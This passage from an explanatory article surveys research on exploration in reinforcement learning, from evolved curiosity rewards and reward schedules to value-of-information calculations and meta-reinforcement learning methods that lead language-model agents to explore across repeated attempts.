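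In a third environment, A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for collecting the better object turned negative. Policy entropy rose, and the agent adapted quickly when the values changed. Exploration therefore increased before there was any new evidence that the old behaviour would stop earning reward. But the swaps always came at the same interval, so the network could learn when to expect them. Unpredictable swaps would be a harder test. The agents' training also included a small fixed entropy bonus, so the learned reward was not the only source of exploration.

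The learned reward also worked for new agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed, and for agents with a different learning algorithm. This kind of drive can therefore outlast the agents used to find it.

### Evolved schedules

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let an evolutionary search choose how three extra rewards should change over training. The task reward always stayed at full strength:

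total reward = task reward + 0.003 × (w₁ × agency + w₂ × novelty + w₃ × proximity)

Agency is 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, direction or what it is carrying. Novelty is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the current state. Proximity rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. Each of the three weights had five adjustable points spread over training, so a schedule had 15 numbers.

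Four evolutionary algorithms each searched for 15 generations, with a population of up to 12 schedules. For every schedule, the program trained a new agent and scored it on the task reward alone. Both tasks were small grids with locked doors. In DoorKey, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square. In KeyCorridor, it had to go through two doors to pick up a ball. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then retrained agents with each winning schedule from ten random starting points, or seeds. The table gives the average score, its standard deviation across seeds, and the extra reward with the largest weight at the end of training:

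| Search algorithm | DoorKey | Largest at end | KeyCorridor | Largest at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-SHADE | 0.744 ± 0.083 | Proximity | 0.266 ± 0.408 | Novelty |
| DE | 0.730 ± 0.119 | Novelty | 0.266 ± 0.408 | Novelty |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 ± 0.139 | Novelty | 0.902 ± 0.105 | Proximity |
| xNES | 0.672 ± 0.139 | Novelty | 0.755 ± 0.223 | Proximity |
| None (task reward only) | 0.668 ± 0.135 | – | 0.871 ± 0.094 | – |

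All eight winning schedules began with novelty as the largest weight. On DoorKey, three of the four also ended that way, but the one with the highest score had moved to proximity in the final third of training. On KeyCorridor, the two schedules that stayed with novelty failed completely on seven of the ten seeds.

These differences are uncertain. L-SHADE's lead over the task reward on DoorKey is 0.076, only about one and a half times its standard error. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test for statistical significance because ten seeds might be too few to detect effects of this size. The searches also trained every candidate from a single seed, so a schedule could win because it suited that seed. On KeyCorridor, the best score never improved after the first generation, so evolution did little beyond picking the best of its initial candidates.

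The plotted weights are shares that add up to one, so they don't show how large the extra rewards are compared with the task reward. Novelty may therefore have little influence late in training even if its weight is large. CMA-ES and xNES produced identical weight curves on KeyCorridor but scored 0.902 and 0.755, possibly because the actual weights differed in size.

The novelty reward itself also shrinks. DoorKey has at most 576 states, based on 36 squares, four directions, two door states, and whether the agent has the key. If the counts run over all 2 million training steps, the average state gets at least 3,400 visits, and its novelty reward falls below 0.02. The proximity reward is still 0.5 when the agent is at half the maximum distance from the goal. With equal weights, proximity would add about 30 times as much as novelty.

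Three hand-designed schedules did worse than the task reward alone. Equal weights scored zero on both tasks, as did a schedule that imitated human development by moving from agency to novelty to proximity. The reverse order scored zero on DoorKey and 0.628 on KeyCorridor. This may be because agency and proximity keep adding reward until the episode ends, so the agent can gain by delaying the finish.

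### When selection has a reason to act

The corridor experiment is good evidence that selection for task success can keep a strong exploratory drive for a whole lifetime. Food kept moving and the agent couldn't remember where it had looked, so exploring stayed useful. The learned reward in the invisible-goal environment is equally good evidence that selection can produce a drive that switches off. There, exploring was no longer useful once the agent had found the single fixed goal. The evolved schedules are weaker evidence that novelty is useful early in training, and they don't show whether selection would keep or remove it later.

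Selection can shape a drive only if the drive affects success. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), which simulated a population with births and deaths, found that the rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than those for normal food. The study did not include a reward for curiosity, but a curiosity bonus with little effect on survival might drift in the same way.

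A drive also reflects the environments in which the search selected it. If the worms in the corridors began to reappear in the same place, the bonus for neglected actions would keep rewarding the agent for leaving until a new search replaced the reward function.

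## Exploration learned from task reward alone

The worm-eating agents explored to collect a built-in reward. An agent with an exploratory strategy doesn't need one, because it can work out, or has learned, that exploring now brings more task reward later.

### The price of one trial

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.6. Option B gives the same reward every time, but the agent doesn't know whether that reward is 1, which has a probability of 0.4, or 0. B's expected reward is therefore 0.4, so an agent that considers only its next reward will never try it.

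A single try reveals everything about B. If the agent has T choices left and tries B first, it has a 0.4 chance of collecting 1 every time. Otherwise it gets nothing once and then takes A for the remaining T − 1 choices:

try B first = 0.4 × T + 0.6 × 0.6 × (T − 1) = 0.76T − 0.36

always take A = 0.6T

| Choices left (T) | Try B first | Always take A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
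| 3 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 7.24 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 75.64 | 60.00 |

Trying B is worthwhile when T is at least 3. The trial lowers reward by 0.2 on average, because B's expected reward is 0.4 and A's is 0.6. But it also gives the agent a 0.4 chance of getting an extra 0.4 on every later choice, an average gain of 0.16 per choice. This expected benefit of knowing more before a decision is called the value of information.

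After one trial, an agent trained on task reward alone settles on the better option permanently, whether it gets to choose three times or three million times. An agent with an exploratory drive may never settle. Suppose it gets a bonus of 0.5 whenever it picks a different option from last time, and B turns out to give a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for A. Alternating between A and B earns an average of 0.8 in task reward plus 0.5 in bonus per choice, a total of 1.3, while staying with B earns only 1. The agent therefore keeps switching and loses an average of 0.2 in task reward per choice, although it has nothing left to learn.

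The strategy works only if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. If the choices go on forever, the trial is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.56. The agent also has to remember what it found, and B has to stay the same for a while, because a trial is useless if B is redrawn for the next choice.

Suppose the environment replaces B every n choices on average and tells the agent each time. Trying each new B once gains 0.16(n − 1) − 0.2 per replacement, compared with always taking A. This is 4.44 when n is 30, 1.24 when n is 10 and 0.12 when n is 3, but −0.2 when n is 1. The agent keeps exploring without a bonus as long as the replacements continue and are not too frequent.

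### Would a capable mind get bored?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this kind of calculation against the hopeful view that any sufficiently intelligent machine would come to love discovery and variety as people do. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in the online supplement to their book, argues that a capable machine will investigate things because knowledge makes almost any goal easier to reach. People investigate partly because they enjoy it, but a machine could do the same work by estimating what the information is worth. If it already does this well, adding a pleasure in discovery would not help it achieve its existing goals.

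The supplement compares this to a drug that makes someone love opening car doors. The drug wouldn't make them better at buying groceries, and they might keep opening and closing the door without going anywhere.

One objection is that the benefits of curiosity are often impossible to estimate. Someone who digs at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason may find treasure. The supplement's answer is that a machine could learn from past cases that such investigations are sometimes worthwhile, and adopt a general policy. It might investigate strange noises every time, but discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort.

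The supplement illustrates boredom with a superintelligence whose only goal is to consume tasty cheesecake. It has a billion galaxies and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never repeating itself, until further improvements became negligible. Then it would make the best one until the end of time. A person would find this unbearably dull, but it would be the best strategy for the machine's goal.

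One reply is that exploration stays useful for as long as much remains unknown, so an agent with a difficult goal would behave as if it got bored anyway. The two-option example is too small to test this, because one trial exhausts it. Suppose instead that the agent has an endless supply of new options. Each pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and one try reveals the amount. If the best option so far pays x, one more trial costs x − 0.5 on average. The new option has a chance of 1 − x of being better, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. The agent should therefore try something new as long as:

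(T − 1) × (1 − x)²/2 > x − 0.5

Solving for x gives the point at which it should stop:

x = √T / (√T + 1)

| Choices at the start | Good enough to stop at first | Average number of trials, at most | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.909 | 11 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 101 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,001 | 0.1% |

Exploration can go on for a long time. An agent with a million choices may try a thousand options without repeating one, and anyone watching could mistake this strategy for a taste for novelty. But the share of exploratory choices shrinks as the future gets longer, and in a world that doesn't change, the agent eventually switches to repetition permanently. If new and possibly better options kept appearing, the agent would explore again, but only as much as the improvement was worth.

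This establishes what an ideal agent would do, but not what training would produce. The essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three meanings of "curiosity": something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in working out how the world works. A capable AI will need the behaviours, but the essay argues that it need not have the drive or value discovery for its own sake.

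A commenter on the essay disagrees about the drive, arguing that although a superintelligence could explore by planning, an AI has to become superintelligent first, and until then a curiosity drive would be an effective way to improve its models and abilities. The worm experiments support part of this, since the reward for neglected actions helped only agents with too little memory or foresight. A footnote in the supplement says that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about which information to pursue. The supplement also suggests that such an AI might later replace its drive with a more efficient calculation. Nobody has tested this, and an agent that valued exploring for its own sake would have a reason to keep the drive.

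Another commenter argues that training on reward alone teaches exploration only where exploring increases reward, so whether an agent learns to explore depends on its environment. Machines that share what they learn may also need to explore less individually. Each robot in a fleet could stick to a different hypothesis while a shared model learns from their successes and failures. Similarly, a hundred agents that take turns making one choice each between A and B, and report their results, are in the same position as one agent with a hundred choices, so only one of them has to try B.

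### A greedy objective with a memory

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained an agent on task reward alone to see whether it would learn to explore. They expected learning to explore to require the same three conditions as in the example (a recurring task, a memory and enough foresight), and they varied each in turn.

The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model that the researchers retrained to estimate the value of each possible action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. After each episode, the program had a 1/n chance of replacing the agent's task with a new one, so each task lasted n episodes on average. An episode discount factor, normally 0.9, set how much the agent valued rewards in later episodes.

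In one set of tasks, the agent chose among three slot machines with unknown odds. In the other, it had to cross a small grid with holes in it to reach a goal, and earned 1/t for arriving after t steps. The researchers compared the slot-machine results with ε-greedy exploration and with Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a random guess of each machine's payout from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest guess. In these results, 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the answer in advance:

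| Average episodes per task (n) | Slot machines: ε-greedy | Slot machines: Thompson sampling | Slot machines: trained agent | Grid: trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

On tasks that lasted 30 episodes, the agent did better than both hand-designed rules, although it received no reward for trying unfamiliar machines. Rentschler and Roberts point out that the two rules are designed for good performance in the very long run, so a method trained for short tasks could beat them.

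They then limited how many tokens of its history the agent could read, with n at 30:

| Tokens of memory | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | – |

The agent needed far more memory on the grid because each episode there takes many steps. On the slot machines, 256 tokens were enough, and the agent failed only when its memory was cut to 32 tokens.

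Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurrence or memory. Their scores support a slightly weaker claim, because they measure reward, not exploration. When every episode brings a new set of machines (n = 1), no agent can do better than random play on average, however much it explores. A score near zero in that case shows that exploring was useless, but an agent that had stopped exploring would get the same score as one that explored all the time. Counting how often the agent tried unfamiliar machines would distinguish the two.

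The researchers recorded where the agent went on one grid over ten runs. In the first three episodes of a task, it spent 85 per cent of its time on the starting square and the one next to it. It spent about 9 per cent of its time in holes at first and almost none later, so it learned to avoid them. Some runs never found the goal, and the worst failures came from agents that kept walking into walls. This search strategy looks useful but rather poor.

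#### Exploring without foresight

Removing foresight hurt performance surprisingly little. With the episode discount factor at zero, training gives no credit for rewards in later episodes, so the agent should always take A in the example with options A and B. Yet it performed about as well as before on the slot machines, and its score on the grid fell only from 0.67 to 0.41.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network approximated Thompson sampling by accident, because its value estimates varied with small details of its history, much as random draws would, and varied less as evidence accumulated. In support, they found that the agent's choices differed a lot between runs at the start of a task and became more consistent later. An agent whose early estimates were inaccurate might show the same pattern, and the researchers acknowledge having no theory of the mechanism.

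If they are right, this agent's exploration is closer to randomness in the policy than to a calculation of the value of information. Thompson sampling would pick B on 40 per cent of first choices whether the agent had one choice left, when trying B can't help, or a thousand, when it should try B. Like a bonus based on information gain, this randomness fades because the agent becomes more certain.

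The paper's title overstates how little exploration the agent needed. A program that chose actions at random generated all of the agent's training data, and the researchers also filled the agent's memory with random episodes before each test. The agent learned from task reward which actions were valuable after a given history, but it never had to collect the experience it learned from. The result shows that a greedy objective can produce an agent that explores when another program does the exploring during training.

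### When random actions never find the reward

Training on data from a random agent worked on a small grid because random movement sometimes reaches the goal there. In the maze with ten junctions, random movement almost never reaches the goal, so the data would contain almost no rewards and an agent could hardly learn a search strategy from it.

*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) restores a bonus for this reason. Its agent also learns over many related tasks, but has two policies. The first explores a new task for several episodes, and the second uses what the first found to earn as much task reward as possible in the last episode. Only the exploration policy gets the bonus, together with a share of the task reward.

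The bonus measures how much an experience reveals about which task the agent is in. The program trains two predictors of the next state and reward. One sees only the agent's experience so far, and the other also knows the identity of the task:

bonus = error without knowing the task − error when the task is known

Suppose the goal is at one of four places, with equal probability. When the agent checks the first place, a predictor that isn't given the task predicts a reward of 0.25, with an average squared error of about 0.19. An informed predictor, which is given the task, makes no error. The agent's bonus is the difference between the two errors, so it gets about 0.19 for the visit. Random noise is equally unpredictable to both predictors, so their errors cancel. In a test with a noisy region, the informed predictor's average error there was 1.312 late in training, but the average bonus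 was −0.006, and the agent no longer explored the region.

Early in training, the bonus works more like ordinary curiosity. The informed predictor learns faster, so the difference between the errors is large wherever the agent has little experience. This leads the agent to its first rewards. Later, the bonus is high mainly in places where a goal might be.

Zhang and colleagues report much better results than earlier methods on simulated movement and manipulation tasks with rare rewards. Calculating their bonus requires the task's identity, so it can be done only during training. On a new task, the agent no longer receives the bonus but still uses the exploration strategy it learned from it. In contrast, the learned reward functions of Zheng and colleagues kept rewarding their agents throughout each new lifetime.

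### Language model agents that get several attempts

A language model agent can keep earlier attempts in its prompt, which gives it the memory that exploration requires, but that isn't always enough to make it explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked in 2024 whether language models could explore using only the information in their prompts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as finding that the models did not explore reliably without substantial help.

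Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt on its own, so an attempt that fails but reveals something useful earns no more than any other failure. A method called LaMer has the agent make up to three attempts from the same starting position, stopping when one succeeds. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next, and reads it during the next attempt.

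Training then credits the actions in one attempt with rewards from later ones. If g₀, g₁ and g₂ are the returns of the three attempts, the return at the start of the first is:

G = g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂

Here γ discounts whole attempts instead of single steps, and is usually 0.6. Suppose an agent gets a second attempt only if the first fails, and success on either is worth 1. A cautious agent that learns nothing from failure has a 40 per cent chance of success on each attempt, so its expected return is 0.4 + 0.24γ. An agent that uses the first attempt to investigate has a 20 per cent chance of success on that attempt and a 90 per cent chance on the second, so its expected return is 0.2 + 0.72γ. Investigating is better when γ is above about 0.42. When γ is 0.6, the cautious agent's expected return is 0.54 and the investigating agent's is 0.63.

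Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, on Minesweeper, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. GiGPO was the best of the ordinary methods:

| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
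| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The GiGPO agent gained at most three points from two extra attempts. On Minesweeper and Webshop, where some information is hidden at the start, the LaMer agent did worse than the GiGPO agent on its first attempt but much better afterwards. An agent that gave up some immediate reward for information would show this pattern. But LaMer also had less practice at first attempts, which may explain part of its lower score. Both methods used 24 attempts per task in each update, and at most eight of LaMer's were first attempts.

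Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so improvement there can't come from uncovering anything hidden. The agent must be learning which plans fail. Its gain depended heavily on what it carried over between attempts:

| What the agent could reread | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
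| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

These are success rates within three attempts. With only the raw record, the LaMer agent did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban. Reflections alone gave the best results on all three tasks, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. LaMer also trains the agent to write these reflections, using the reward from the next attempt. A memory therefore has to be in a form the agent can use, which is assumed in the simple example with A and B.

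The best discount factor also varied by task, so giving later attempts more weight did not always help. Intermediate values such as 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, and a higher value, around 0.9, worked best for Minesweeper.

Jiang and colleagues also sampled several attempts at each task and measured how much the actions varied, using the entropy over distinct action sequences. The untrained model's attempts varied most, and LaMer preserved more of that variety than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Variety alone helped little, since the untrained model solved only 8.6 per cent of Minesweeper boards in three attempts.

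The strategy carried over to some new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. The LaMer agent succeeded on 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 per cent for the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and on 50.2 per cent of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0 per cent. It also kept its lead when the researchers added boxes to Sokoban or mines to Minesweeper, though both agents got worse. Training LaMer took about twice as long because the attempts in a sequence must run one after another.

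High scores like these are evidence that the agent explores as a strategy for earning reward, since every reward in training came from the task. An agent with a drive to explore would keep exploring after it knew what to do, even when this reduced its reward. LaMer ends each sequence at the first success, so its results provide no evidence of such a drive. Researchers could test for one by giving the agent the same Minesweeper board again after it had won. An agent that explores only as a strategy should repeat the winning moves, while one that had come to value exploring would sometimes click elsewhere.
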